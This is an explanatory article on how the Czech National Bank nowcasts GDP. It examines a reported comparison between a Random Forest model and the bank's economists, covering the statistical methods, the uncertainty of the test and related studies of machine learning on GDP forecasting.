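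Shapley values explain the model's estimate, so a large value for electricity doesn't mean that electricity use caused the growth. Related indicators also split their contribution. If the table contained the electricity series twice, each copy would typically get about half, and both might look unimportant. German exports and the Ifo survey overlap in much the same way. And when a program swaps in past values one indicator at a time, it can create combinations that never occur, such as booming industrial output with collapsing electricity consumption. The forest's estimates for such combinations mean little.

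### What is known about the bank's model

The model Michl described in Kyoto, as EconoTimes summarises it, matches a standard Random Forest. Each of the 1,000 models uses "a random part" of the data, which could mean random quarters, random indicators or both.

EconoTimes names only two of the indicators, electricity consumption and truck traffic. It does not say what year the data begin, how the bank fills the gaps at the end of each series, or whether the table includes the pandemic quarters. It reports that the bank published further details in a blog.

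The summary also gives no settings apart from the number of trees. It omits the size of the smallest permitted group and the number of indicators the program may use at each split, for which common software packages have different defaults. The randomForest package for R uses a third of the indicators at each split and normally stops dividing groups of five quarters or fewer. The Python library scikit-learn uses all the indicators and keeps splitting until it can divide the quarters no further. Two analysts who each ran "a Random Forest with 1,000 trees" on the same table could therefore get noticeably different estimates.

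Retraining, which Michl said AI helps with, means rebuilding the trees after new data arrive. Each new quarter adds a row to the data, and revisions change some of the older rows. EconoTimes does not report how often the bank retrains the model, or whether its staff have changed the indicators or settings. Rebuilding the same forest with updated data is routine, but choosing new indicators after seeing where the model went wrong involves human judgement, even if nobody adjusts the resulting estimate.

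## How the economists make their estimate, and what it is used for

The bank's economists also start from models, one of which is a Random Forest. *CNB's Forecasting and Policy Analyses System* (2024), the bank's description of its forecasting tools as of October 2024, lists eight models for estimating current GDP growth. The bank averages their results, giving more weight to models that have been more accurate, and economists can then depart from the average.

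If the economists in the Kyoto comparison used these tools, they could see a Random Forest's estimate and seven others before making their own. Their score would then measure how well people do with help from machine learning, so it would be weak evidence of how well they would do without it.

### Eight models and their average

The eight models use about 30 data series. Five of the models are machine-learning methods: a random forest, a support vector machine, and ridge, LASSO and elastic net regression. The others include the Rushin index and dynamic factor models.

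The three regressions deal with a common problem. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients that make the squared errors on past quarters as small as possible. With 30 indicators and only about 100 quarters, it will use some of the indicators to fit accidents. LASSO therefore adds a penalty and minimises

Σ (*y* − estimate)² + *k* Σ |*b*|,

where *y* is GDP growth, the *b*s are the coefficients and *k* sets the size of the penalty. An indicator stays in the equation only if it reduces the squared errors by more than its coefficient costs. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients instead, which shrinks them but rarely removes any indicator completely. Elastic net uses both penalties. A support vector machine ignores errors smaller than a chosen margin, so it does not adjust itself to fit every small miss.

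A common way to weight such models is by the inverse of their past squared errors. Suppose one model has typically missed by 0.2 percentage points and another by 0.4. The ratio of their squared errors is one to four, so the first gets 80% of the weight and the second 20%. If they now estimate growth at 0.5% and 0.1%, the weighted average is 0.42%.

According to the Czech National Bank, this set of models reduced the error of the GDP nowcast by almost 20% in the turbulent period after 2021, in tests on quarters the models had not seen.

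### A dynamic factor model in two equations

A dynamic factor model relies on the fact that most indicators rise and fall together over the business cycle. In *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, Rusnák writes it as

*x*ₜ = Λ*f*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

*f*ₜ = *A*₁*f*ₜ₋₁ + … + *A*ₚ*f*ₜ₋ₚ + *u*ₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t* | the month |
| *x*ₜ | the changes in all the monthly indicators, rescaled so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one |
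| *f*ₜ | the common factors, which nobody observes directly |
| Λ | the loadings, which measure how strongly each indicator moves with each factor |
| *ε*ₜ | the part of each indicator's movement that the factors do not explain |
| *A*₁ … *A*ₚ | coefficients that set how much the factors' values in the previous *p* months affect this month's |
| *u*ₜ | new shocks to the factors in month *t* |

Rusnák used a single factor and two earlier months (*p* = 2). Adding more factors made the forecasts worse. With one factor, the first equation sets each indicator equal to its loading times the factor, plus a term specific to that indicator. Suppose the loading is 0.35 for German exports and 0.05 for construction output. If the factor is 2, the model predicts growth 0.7 standard deviations above average for German exports and 0.1 above average for construction output. These numbers are made up, but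 in his estimates foreign series did have the largest loadings and construction had one of the smallest.

The model works backwards from the indicators to estimate the factor. Strong German exports raise the estimate considerably, while strong construction output hardly changes it. The second equation helps estimate the factor in months with few data, because a factor that was high in April and May is likely to be high in June too.

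GDP enters as one more series with its own loading, but its monthly growth is unobserved. Let *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ be growth in the three months of the quarter, and *y*₀ and *y*₋₁ growth in the last two months of the quarter before. Quarterly growth is then roughly proportional to

*y*₃ + 2*y*₂ + 3*y*₁ + 2*y*₀ + *y*₋₁.

Growth in the first month of the quarter counts three times as much as growth in the third because it raises output in all three months rather than only the last. The weights add up to nine, and six belong to months that are over by the end of the quarter's first month. This is why a fairly early nowcast can work, although many of the data for those months are still missing when the first month ends.

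The model also shows why its estimate changed. If the model forecast 0.5% growth in industrial output and the published figure is 1.5%, the surprise is one point. If each point of surprise in industry adds 0.05 points to estimated GDP growth, the nowcast rises by 0.05 points. Rusnák considered this ability to explain a forecast almost as important to policymakers as its accuracy. Unlike a Random Forest, the model can produce estimates outside the range of past growth.

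### Where judgement comes in

The economists also estimate GDP from its components:

GDP = household consumption + government consumption + fixed investment + change in inventories + exports − imports.

The economists estimate consumption mainly from wages and government budget measures, and exports from foreign demand and the exchange rate. Imports depend on domestic demand and exports, because Czech exports contain many imported parts. There are no reliable early data on inventories, the goods firms hold in stock, so the economists estimate these mainly by judgement.

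Judgement matters most when the economists know something the data do not yet show, such as a coming rise in the minimum wage or a large investment project a company has announced. They also have to decide whether a change in the data will last. If firms pay a one-off wage bonus, for instance, the economists can stop the longer forecast from treating it as the start of faster wage growth. When the pandemic broke out, the short-term team prepared the outlook for the whole forecast period, and the bank's main model served mostly as a check on consistency.

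To measure how much judgement helps, the Czech National Bank compared its actual forecasts for 2010 to 2019 with what its main model would have produced without adjustments. The root mean square error of the actual forecasts was 41% lower for GDP growth one quarter ahead and 28% lower four quarters ahead. For inflation, it was 66% and 18% lower.

The comparison favours the economists, so the 41% is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks. As part of their adjustments, the economists put the near-term GDP outlook into the main model, and that outlook comes partly from statistical models. The 41% therefore probably includes the benefit of the early data as well as the economists' own knowledge. The model they were compared with was also not built for nowcasting, so the result does not show that economists can improve on a Random Forest.

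### How accurate the economists have been

A better test of the economists is to set them against a model that was built for the same job. Rusnák compared the bank's nowcasts with those of his dynamic factor model for 31 quarters between 2005 and 2012. The economists made theirs at the end of each quarter, using equations for the components of GDP and adjusting the results by judgement. He also tested a naive rule that repeats the last published growth rate, and bridge equations, which are simple regressions of GDP on individual monthly indicators. He gives most errors relative to that of the naive rule. Converted to percentage points and measured against the first published GDP figure, the root mean square errors are:

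| Method | Current quarter, 2005–2012 | Current quarter, to mid-2008 | Current quarter, from mid-2008 | One quarter ahead, 2005–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last published growth rate | 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Bridge equations | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| The bank's economists | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Average of economists and factor model | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

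So a model that used no judgement had roughly matched the bank's economists on the current quarter more than a decade before the Kyoto lecture. The economists were somewhat better one quarter ahead, but the two were again comparable further ahead, up to six quarters. Other models that mix monthly and quarterly data did no better than the bank at short horizons in those years, but the best of them matched or slightly beat it at longer ones.

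When growth is calm, economists can have little room to improve on repeating the last growth figure. In the years before mid-2008, that method had a root mean square error of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the economists. If errors follow a bell curve, the average error is about 0.8 times the root mean square error, or about 0.26 for the economists. That is not far from the 0.21 that Michl reported for the years since 2023.

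The size of the errors also depends on which official GDP figure the forecasts are compared with. If they are compared with GDP growth as the statistical office had revised it by December 2012, the economists' error for the current quarter rises from 0.48 to 0.69 and the factor model's from 0.49 to 0.73.

The most useful result may be the last row of the table. Over the whole period, a plain average of the two nowcasts was more accurate than either alone, because they often missed in different directions. The errors in the table imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the economists' misses and the model's. Rusnák checked this with the regression

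*y* = *α* + *β*₁ × (economists' nowcast) + *β*₂ × (model's nowcast) + error.

If the economists had already used all the information the model could provide, *β*₂ would be close to zero. It was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for *β*₁. But the effect came from the crisis years. Before mid-2008, *β*₂ was only 0.11, with a standard error of 0.41, so the model may have added nothing.

Between 1995 and 2015, the bank's forecasts of annual GDP growth showed no systematic bias and were about as accurate as those of international institutions, though some results were weaker around recessions. *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts* (Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková, 2026) compared the bank's 2024 forecasts with those of about ten other institutions and found similar accuracy on GDP growth for both 2024 and 2025.

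The 2024 forecasts were wrong in both directions. The winter forecast underestimated the speed of the recovery because household consumption was surprisingly strong. The spring and summer forecasts then overestimated growth in late 2024 and early 2025 because foreign demand stayed weak. In the autumn forecast, interest rates could fall to nearly 3% in 2025, but the bank stopped at 3.5% because it was worried about rising property and services prices.

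Moučka and colleagues also report that in the turbulent years before 2023, the bank repeatedly overestimated how badly shocks would hurt the Czech economy. The economists' judgement had therefore sometimes pushed their estimates in the wrong direction. This more systematic error was one reason the bank added new nowcasting models in 2023.

### From the nowcast to the interest rate

The Czech National Bank makes a full forecast four times a year, and each takes about a month, according to the bank's *The macroeconomic forecast*. Its core model, g3+, is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a type that derives the path of the economy from equations for how households, firms, the government and the central bank behave, given what they expect in the future. In g3+, 30% of households spend everything they earn, while the rest can save and borrow. The foreign part of the model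 covers six euro-area countries that buy about 60% of Czech exports.

The GDP nowcast is part of this model's starting point, and the economists have to express it as a combination of economic shocks, such as stronger foreign demand or higher productivity. The same growth figure can lead to different interest rates depending on the shocks they choose, because strong demand tends to push prices up while higher productivity tends to hold them down. The model then calculates paths for output, inflation, the exchange rate and the interest rate. The board focuses mainly on inflation 12 to 18 months ahead, because a change in interest rates takes about that long to have its effect.

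An error in the nowcast carries over into the forecast of annual growth. If the nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2026 is 0.2 percentage points too high and all later quarterly growth forecasts are right, estimated output is 0.2% too high in every quarter of 2027. It is also 0.2% too high in one quarter of 2026, which raises that year's total by 0.05%. The forecast of annual growth for 2027 is therefore about 0.15 percentage points too high.

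The effect on the interest rate is probably small. The clearest guide is the rule that g3+ uses for the euro area:

rate = 0.791 × last quarter's rate + 0.209 × [neutral rate + 0.198 × output gap + 2 × (expected inflation − target)].

The neutral rate neither stimulates nor slows the economy, and the output gap is the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. If the estimated gap is 0.2 points too high, the interest rate rises by less than 0.01 points in the first quarter, and by about 0.04 points if the error persists. An equal error in expected inflation has ten times the effect. For comparison, the bank raised its rate by 0.25 points in June 2026. The Czech part of g3+ contains no output gap, so an error in Czech GDP presumably affects the Czech interest rate mainly by changing the inflation forecast.

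A nowcast that is a few hundredths of a percentage point more accurate would hardly ever change an interest-rate decision. In ordinary quarters, foreign shocks are the main source of uncertainty in the model's forecasts. Repeated errors in the same direction would matter more, and so would a miss of several percentage points, as in a pandemic.

### What the external reviews said about g3+

The three external reviews that the bank published in November 2024 were mostly about this longer forecast. *Branching paths* (Hinge, 2025) gives large forecast errors as one reason for the reviews. Another was that in 2022 g3+ produced a path in which the policy rate rose to 11%. The board strongly disagreed and stopped raising the rate at 7%.

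John Muellbauer, an economist at Oxford, recommended replacing g3+. He pointed out that the model has no banks and no asset prices, and he thought its account of household spending might explain the 11%. When inflation rises and the interest rate stays the same, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. Households in the model respond by spending more, so rates have to rise sharply. Muellbauer argued that real households are more likely to cut back because inflation erodes their wages and savings, so a much smaller rise is enough. If he is right, a more accurate nowcast would not have solved the problem.

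He preferred a semi-structural model, which takes its general form from economic theory but estimates more of the relationships from data. About 62% of central banks in a 2024 survey used such a model for their main forecast. Roman Šustek, of Queen Mary University of London, wanted to keep and improve g3+, partly because the bank's staff know it well. He also suggested making purely statistical forecasts alongside it and discussing why the two sets of forecasts differ. Karel Brůna and Martin Mandel, of the Prague University of Economics and Business, recommended running g3+ and a semi-structural model side by side for a while.

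The reviewers agreed that the Czech National Bank should depend less on one model and do more research. Šustek calculated that researchers made up 0.67% of the bank's staff, compared with 3.1% at the Swedish and Finnish central banks. The bank has since set up a research and statistics department, and its *Less theory, more reality* describes work on two semi-structural models.

### Who the human judge is

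Michl's remark that "the judge remains human" can refer to the economists in the monetary department, who can overrule a model when they make the forecast, or to the seven-member board, which can overrule the economists. The published forecast is the staff's, but the board may present a different view or adopt one of the staff's alternative scenarios, and it alone decides on interest rates.

Other central banks divide the responsibility differently. The Czech National Bank's *Central banks’ macroeconomic forecasts* reports on a 2023 survey of 22 of them. Staff were formally responsible for the forecast at 11 banks and the board at five, while at the rest staff and board shared responsibility. All 22 combined models with judgement, and only two put judgement first. Banks that relied more on judgement reported fewer problems during the pandemic and the energy crisis, though this is their own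 assessment, not a comparison of forecast errors.

*Czech central bank to develop new model for policymaking, c.banker says* (Lopatka, 2024) reports that the bank's board did not always follow its own monetary department, mainly when the department suggested higher rates to bring inflation down faster in 2022 and early 2023. The board therefore overruled economists as well as a model. Inflation returned to 2% in early 2024 with a peak rate of 7%, so a rate of 11% was not necessary to get there. This does not show whether higher rates would have brought inflation down sooner, or how much they would have reduced output.

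A nowcast is a much smaller task, and the case for human judgment in making one rests mostly on things that an accuracy score does not measure. A Random Forest that estimates growth at 0.5% does not provide the breakdown into consumption, investment and exports that the longer forecast needs. It does not show whether a jump in output came from a one-off delivery or from lasting demand. It also cannot produce a scenario for an event without precedent in its data, such as the complete halt to Russian energy supplies that the bank's staff analysed in 2022. Other models could do some of this, but people would still have to choose the assumptions.

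But the economists' work is slow and expensive. If a single forest can match them on the headline number within minutes, the bank might reasonably let it produce the routine estimate and have the economists spend their time on the breakdown and the scenarios. It would still be wise for them to record their own estimate before seeing the forest's, since the results for 2005 to 2012 suggest that the average of two different nowcasts can be more accurate than either.

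Even if the bank adopted the forest's estimate unchanged, its staff would still have to explain in public why it differed from the official figure.

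## The test: 0.21 against 0.22 percentage points

The test behind the two averages that Michl cited in Kyoto is fair in one important way, because the AI and the economists both made their estimates before anyone knew the official figure. It covers at most 15 quarters, which is probably enough to rule out a very large difference in accuracy but far too few to show which is more accurate.

### What the bank compared

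| | Economists | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Models | all the bank's models | one Random Forest of 1,000 trees |
| Human judgement | yes | none |
| Data and day of the estimate | the same | the same |
| Average error | 0.21 points | 0.22 points |

These details come from EconoTimes' summary of the lecture, which does not list the quarters, give the day in the quarter on which both sides made their estimates, or identify the official GDP figure that the bank used to score them. It also gives no results for other machine-learning models and no test of whether the gap could be due to chance. The bank's blog article on the comparison, *How accurate are AI models at nowcasting GDP?*, was online in Czech by mid-July 2026 as *Vyhodnocení přesnosti AI modelů nowcastingu HDP*.

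The Czech version could cover at most 13 quarters of data, because in mid-July 2026 the newest official figure was for the first quarter of that year. By the time of the lecture, the statistical office would normally have published figures for two more quarters, raising the maximum to 15. The test contains fewer if the live estimates began later in 2023. Fourteen quarters is a reasonable working assumption.

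The main strength of the test is that the estimates were live, meaning they were made before the official figures existed. Someone who builds a model on historical data knows how each quarter turned out. They may drop an indicator because it gave a false alarm in 2012, or keep adjusting the size of the smallest permitted group until the results look good. People can make such choices without noticing, and the choices improve the model's accuracy on past quarters but not necessarily on future ones. Hindsight of this kind can't improve a live estimate. A live test also uses the data as they stood on the day, without later revisions.

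The rule against human intervention also matters, because the 0.22 percentage points would partly reflect the staff's judgement if they had corrected any of the forest's estimates that looked odd.

A live test is slow because it produces only one result per quarter. *Forecasting Czech GDP Using Mixed-Frequency Data Models* compared three kinds of statistical model with the bank's forecasts for 2005 to 2014, using historical data vintages. Researchers can run such a test in a few months, but a live test that started at the beginning of 2023 would need until the end of 2032 to cover as many years.

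### How to calculate the average error

If *y* is official growth in a quarter, *ŷ* the estimate and *n* the number of quarters, then

average error = (|*y*₁ − *ŷ*₁| + |*y*₂ − *ŷ*₂| + … + |*y*ₙ − *ŷ*ₙ|) / *n*.

The figures in this table are invented. The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. The last column is the forest's error minus the economists' error, so a minus sign means the forest was closer.

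| Quarter | Official growth | Economists' estimate | Economists' error | Forest's estimate | Forest's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.4 | 0.4% | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Average | | | 0.200 | | 0.225 | +0.025 |

The economists' average miss was smaller, although each side was closer in two of the four quarters. If the average kept the signs, the forest's misses (−0.1, +0.3, −0.3 and +0.2) would nearly cancel out, making its forecasts look almost perfect.

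An average can also hide one very bad quarter. Suppose the economists missed by 0.15 points in 13 quarters and by a full point in the fourteenth, while the forest missed by 0.22 every time. The averages would be 0.21 and 0.22, as in Kyoto, but the root mean square error would be 0.30 for the economists and 0.22 for the forest. A central bank that worries mostly about large mistakes would prefer the forest. The reverse is equally possible, and the published averages can't rule out either case.

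Over 14 quarters, an average gap of 0.01 points adds up to 0.14 points. If the forest's forecast had been 0.15 points closer in a single quarter, its average error would have been the lower of the two. Both averages are also rounded, so the actual gap could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02 points.

### Which official figure?

The choice of official figure can matter more than the gap between the AI and the economists. The Czech Statistical Office's preliminary estimate in April 2025 put first-quarter growth at 0.5%, but its fuller estimate a month later put it at 0.8%. An economist who had estimated 0.5% would therefore have had no error by the first figure and an error of 0.3 percentage points by the second. The estimate for the second quarter also rose by 0.3 points, from 0.2% to 0.5%.

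Such revisions may not affect both sides equally. If one side's estimate is above both versions of the official figure and the other's is below both, an upward revision reduces the first side's error and increases the second's. The effect may also be systematic. A forest is trained on past growth figures that the office has mostly revised already, so it may tend to predict the revised figure. Economists who expect the press to judge them by the preliminary figure may aim for that one instead. The bank could check this by scoring both sides against each release.

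### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists have a standard way to check whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance would produce. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed it in 1995. Their test uses the quarterly gaps, like those in the last column of the invented table. If two forecasters are equally accurate in the long run, these gaps should average out to zero. The test divides the average gap by its standard error, which measures how much that average would vary by luck:

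DM = average gap / (*s* / √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the quarterly gaps. With many quarters, a result above about 2 or below about −2 would turn up only 5% of the time if the two sides were equally accurate, so economists usually take it as evidence of a real difference. In the invented table *s* is 0.15 and *n* is 4, which gives 0.025 / 0.075 = 0.33.

Working with the gaps makes the comparison more precise. If a car factory closes unexpectedly for three weeks, the AI and the economists will probably overestimate growth by a similar amount. That raises both average errors but hardly changes the gap.

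Applying the test to the Kyoto result requires the standard deviation of the bank's quarterly gaps, which EconoTimes does not report. If it is also 0.15 points, the standard error over 14 quarters is 0.15 / √14 = 0.04, and the test result is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25, far below 2. If the two sides were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear in about 80% of such tests.

The same numbers give a 95% interval, a range of long-run gaps compatible with the result. Its half-width is 2.16 × 0.04, or about 0.09 points, so it runs from −0.08 to +0.10. (The multiplier is 2.16 instead of the usual 1.96 because 14 quarters give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.) The forest's long-run error could therefore be anywhere from more than a third lower than the economists' to almost 50% higher.

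The assumed 0.15 matters less than it might seem. If both sides' misses follow a bell curve and average about 0.215 points, *s* depends on how strongly the two sides' misses are correlated. The table shows the results for four correlations.

| Correlation between the two sides' misses | *s* | 95% interval with 14 quarters | Quarters needed to detect a true gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | ±0.13 | 4,150 |
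| 0.6 | 0.19 | ±0.11 | 2,830 |
| just under 0.8 | 0.15 | ±0.09 | 1,760 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | ±0.06 | 950 |

The correlation between the economists and the dynamic factor model was roughly 0.6 from 2005 to 2012. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the interval extends six times the gap that Michl reported on each side.

The last column comes from the formula

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / true gap)²,

in which 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For *s* = 0.15 and a gap of 0.01, *n* is about 1,760 quarters, or 440 years. Larger gaps are easier to find, because doubling the gap cuts the required number of quarters to a quarter. A true gap of 0.05 points would take about 71 quarters, or 18 years. With only 14 quarters, the true gap would have to be about 0.12 points, more than half the economists' average error.

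All this assumes that the gap in one quarter doesn't help predict the gap in the next. If the same side tends to be more accurate for several quarters in a row, 14 quarters contain less information than 14 independent ones would, and the full version of the test increases the standard error to account for this. If the correlation between one quarter's gap and the next were 0.3 and faded steadily over later quarters, the interval would widen from ±0.09 to about ±0.12.

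### "No detectable difference" does not mean "equally good"

A test may show no difference because there is none or because it covers too few quarters to detect one. If the economists' true average error were 0.05 percentage points lower than the forest's, a 14-quarter test would fail to detect the gap about four times in five. Most people would consider that gap a real advantage, since it is about a quarter of the economists' average error.

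To show that the AI and the economists forecast equally well, the bank would first have to decide how large a difference it is willing to ignore, then show that the whole 95% interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.05 points, an interval from −0.08 to +0.10 is too wide. If the average gap stayed at 0.01 points, the bank would need about 57 quarters of results, which it would have in 2037.

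The bank could reasonably reply that a margin of 0.05 is too strict. An error of 0.1 points in the nowcast has very little effect on the interest rate, so a margin of 0.10 may be enough in practice. The interval just fits inside that margin if *s* is 0.15, but not if it is 0.19. The strongest claim that 14 quarters might support is therefore that the AI is about as accurate as the economists, to within 0.1 points. Whether they do support it depends on the quarterly figures, which can't be recovered from the lecture's two averages.

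### Did the economists see the forest's estimate?

The bank's 2024 description of its forecasting tools includes a random forest, but EconoTimes does not report whether that was the model tested. It also does not report whether the economists saw the model's estimate before settling on their own.

If the economists did see the forest's estimate, the two scores would tend to be close however good the economists were on their own. Suppose the forest estimates growth at 0.7% and the economists would have chosen 0.3% on their own. If they compromise on 0.5%, the two estimates are only 0.2 percentage points apart instead of 0.4, and their errors cannot differ by more than 0.2. Without the forest, the economists might have been less accurate, or more accurate if its estimates sometimes misled them.

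The best reply is that the bank has no practical reason to test economists without their tools. It needs to know whether the whole process, with eight models and a team of people, forecasts better than one program. For that purpose, the economists' access to the forest makes the machine's result more impressive, since they could have copied its estimate every time and everything they added reduced the average error by only 0.01 percentage points. Even so, the result would not show that a machine has matched human judgement, because the economists may have used the machine's estimate in making their own.

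The machine's side contains human work as well. People chose the indicators and wrote the program, even if nobody touched the estimates afterwards.

### Did the bank choose the forest after seeing the results?

The titles of both versions of the bank's article refer to AI models in the plural, and the 2024 description lists five machine-learning methods for nowcasting. If the bank kept live records for all five, it could have compared their scores in 2026 and presented the best one.

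This would make the forest look better than it is. Suppose all five methods had a true average error of 0.25 points, and the gap between any two of them varied from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 14 quarters, luck would move each method's score up or down by about

0.15 / √(2 × 14) = 0.028 points.

On average, the measured error of the luckiest of five is about 1.16 such steps, or 0.033 points, below its true value, which would put it at about 0.22. Selection alone can therefore produce an effect three times as large as the gap between the forest and the economists, who had only one record.

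In the bank's defence, a Random Forest was an obvious candidate from the start, because it is among the most widely used machine-learning methods and had done well in tests on foreign GDP. Choosing the best model afterwards also does not change any individual estimate, so the live design still protects against the other forms of hindsight. The bank could remove most of the doubt by publishing the scores of every model it ran and any document from 2023 that names the Random Forest as the model to compare with the economists.

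Otherwise, naming the model now and counting only later quarters would avoid this bias. If the July article already singled out the forest, the second and third quarters of 2026 are free of it, but two quarters are too few for a good test.

### A calm period, and the rule "same as last quarter"

Growth is easier to estimate accurately when it hardly changes. The table shows the Czech Statistical Office's preliminary estimates of quarterly growth, in percent, from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025.

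| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | | −0.3 |
| 2023 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | |

From the start of 2023, growth stayed between −0.3% and 0.7%, with no collapse like that of 2020 and no rebound. It therefore did not matter that the forest cannot give an estimate outside the range of past growth.

The bank cannot be blamed for testing in calm years, since it could not choose the quarters for a live test. Most quarters are fairly calm, so accuracy in such times is worth knowing. It is unclear whether the economists or the forest would forecast better in a crisis, and the result from calm years is not evidence either way. The economists can take account of events missing from the forest's data, but they have overestimated the damage from past shocks.

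A naive rule gives an idea of how hard the task was. Someone who only repeated the previous quarter's growth rate would have been wrong by 0.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2023, exactly right in the second and wrong by 0.4 in the third. Over the 11 quarters from the start of 2023 to September 2025, the misses add up to 2.8 points, an average error of 0.25.

The comparison is approximate, because the bank's average may cover more quarters or use a later GDP release. The economists' error of 0.21 is about 18% lower than the naive rule's, and the forest's 0.22 is about 14% lower. With only 14 quarters, these leads are too small to be confident that either did better than repeating the last number. If the quarterly gap between a nowcast's error and the naive rule's has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the 95% interval for the average gap is about ±0.12, three times the economists'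 lead of 0.04.

A rule that always forecast 0.3% would have done even better, with an average error of 0.20 percentage points. But choosing 0.3% takes hindsight, which the bank's live test prevents. Nobody could have known in January 2023 that it was the best number, and a forecaster who had picked 0.5% would have had an average error of 0.25 points.

The best defence of both the economists and the forest is that the naive rule fails when a nowcast is most useful. The rule cannot signal a recession until the official figure for the first bad quarter is out, and it then predicts another equally bad quarter even if the recovery has already begun. This helps explain why its root mean square error after mid-2008 was about twice the economists'. Part of a nowcast's value comes from its use in downturns, so a few quiet years are a poor guide to that value. But this also limits what the Kyoto result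 can show, because a good nowcast and a crude one can get similar scores in quiet years.

### Will the machine soon be better?

Even year-by-year errors would be weak evidence for Michl's prediction that the machine will soon beat the economists. If the bank split its 14 quarters into two halves, it could compare the average gap between the forest's errors and the economists' in each half. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points per quarter, the change in that gap would have a 95% interval of about ±0.17 points. The forest would have to improve on the economists by nearly as much as its own average error for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

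The forest may still improve, because AI speeds up the staff's work on it and each year brings four new quarters of data. But that adds only about 3% to a table of 120 quarters, and most of the new quarters will closely resemble the existing ones. More data also cannot remove errors caused by events that no early indicator picks up, or by later revisions to GDP.

If the economists can see the forest's estimate, a better forest will also help them. They could match its accuracy by copying it, and would do worse only if their changes made the estimate less accurate on average, for example because they reacted too strongly to bad news. To check for this, the bank could record the forest's estimate, the economists' estimate before they see it, and the one they publish. If the forest's estimates were regularly more accurate than the published ones, the bank would have a reason to stop adjusting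 them.

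## What other tests of machine learning on GDP found

Researchers elsewhere have tested machine learning on GDP over much longer periods than the Czech National Bank has. Most studies from before 2025 found it more accurate than the methods they compared it with. Two comparisons from 2025 were less favourable. In one, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was about as accurate as a central bank's existing models. In the other, simple regressions beat machine learning in all six countries. All these tests used past data, so they lack a live test's protection against hindsight. Their results differ largely because they used benchmarks of very different quality, made forecasts at different points in the quarter, and covered calmer or more volatile years.

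### Two earlier tests on Czech GDP

Gawthorpe (2021) published the first test of random forests on the Czech economy in *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting*. Her model's forecasts were more accurate than those of both the Czech National Bank and the Ministry of Finance one quarter ahead, and similar to theirs over the next four quarters. She submitted the article in March 2020, so her original test could not have covered the pandemic.

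Machine learning did better here than in the test Michl reported, but the timing of the forecasts could explain part of the result. The bank makes a full forecast only once a quarter, so a model that uses every figure available at the end of a quarter may include data that the economists did not have when they finished theirs. Michl's test avoids this problem because both estimates date from the same day.

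Surveys of household and industrial confidence strongly influenced Gawthorpe's forest and were the main reason its forecasts differed from the official ones. Rusnák had found that surveys mattered little to his Czech nowcasts except early in the quarter. The two findings are compatible, since a forecast for a quarter that has not begun cannot use output or sales figures from that quarter.

Kotlan (2023), in *Prediction of Czech GDP using mixed-frequency machine learning models*, got the opposite result. He tested a Random Forest and a ridge regression with the data available at the end of the quarter and again with the data available 40 days later. Neither model beat the estimates of the Czech National Bank or the Czech Statistical Office. The ridge regression did better than the Random Forest.

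Kotlan's work is a bachelor's thesis, assessed by a supervisor and a referee but not reviewed by a journal, so it deserves little weight. The statistical office's estimate is also an odd benchmark for a nowcast. The office now publishes its preliminary figure after about 30 days, so a model that runs ten days later is in effect predicting how that figure will be revised. The failure against the central bank is more relevant, but it comes from one student's attempt with two models.

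### How late in the quarter

The most detailed evidence on a Random Forest comes from the Netherlands. Kant and colleagues tested one on 108 quarters from 1992 to 2018, and it gave the best nowcasts on average. The forest had 400 trees and used 83 monthly series. The study first appeared in 2022 as working paper 754 of the Dutch central bank, and a journal published it in 2025. The table shows the root mean square errors from the revised version, converted to percentage points of quarterly growth.

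| When the estimate is made | Average past growth | Dynamic factor model | LASSO | Random Forest | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month before the quarter | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| First month of the quarter | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Second month | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Third month | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| First month after the quarter | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
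| Second month after the quarter | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The forest was most accurate while few figures for the quarter were out. It hardly improved as more came out, while the dynamic factor model's error fell from 0.66 to 0.53. One likely reason is that the forest spread its weight more evenly over the indicators and changed that weighting less during the quarter. This protects it from a misleading survey in the first month, but also makes it react less to the decisive output figures when they arrive.

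In the first two months of the quarter, the random forest's lead over the factor model was statistically significant on the Diebold–Mariano test, although Kant and colleagues warn that the test is not strictly valid for models that are re-estimated every quarter. The lead was only 0.04 or 0.05 points, and it took 108 quarters to detect, so 14 quarters would probably be too few to detect a lead that small.

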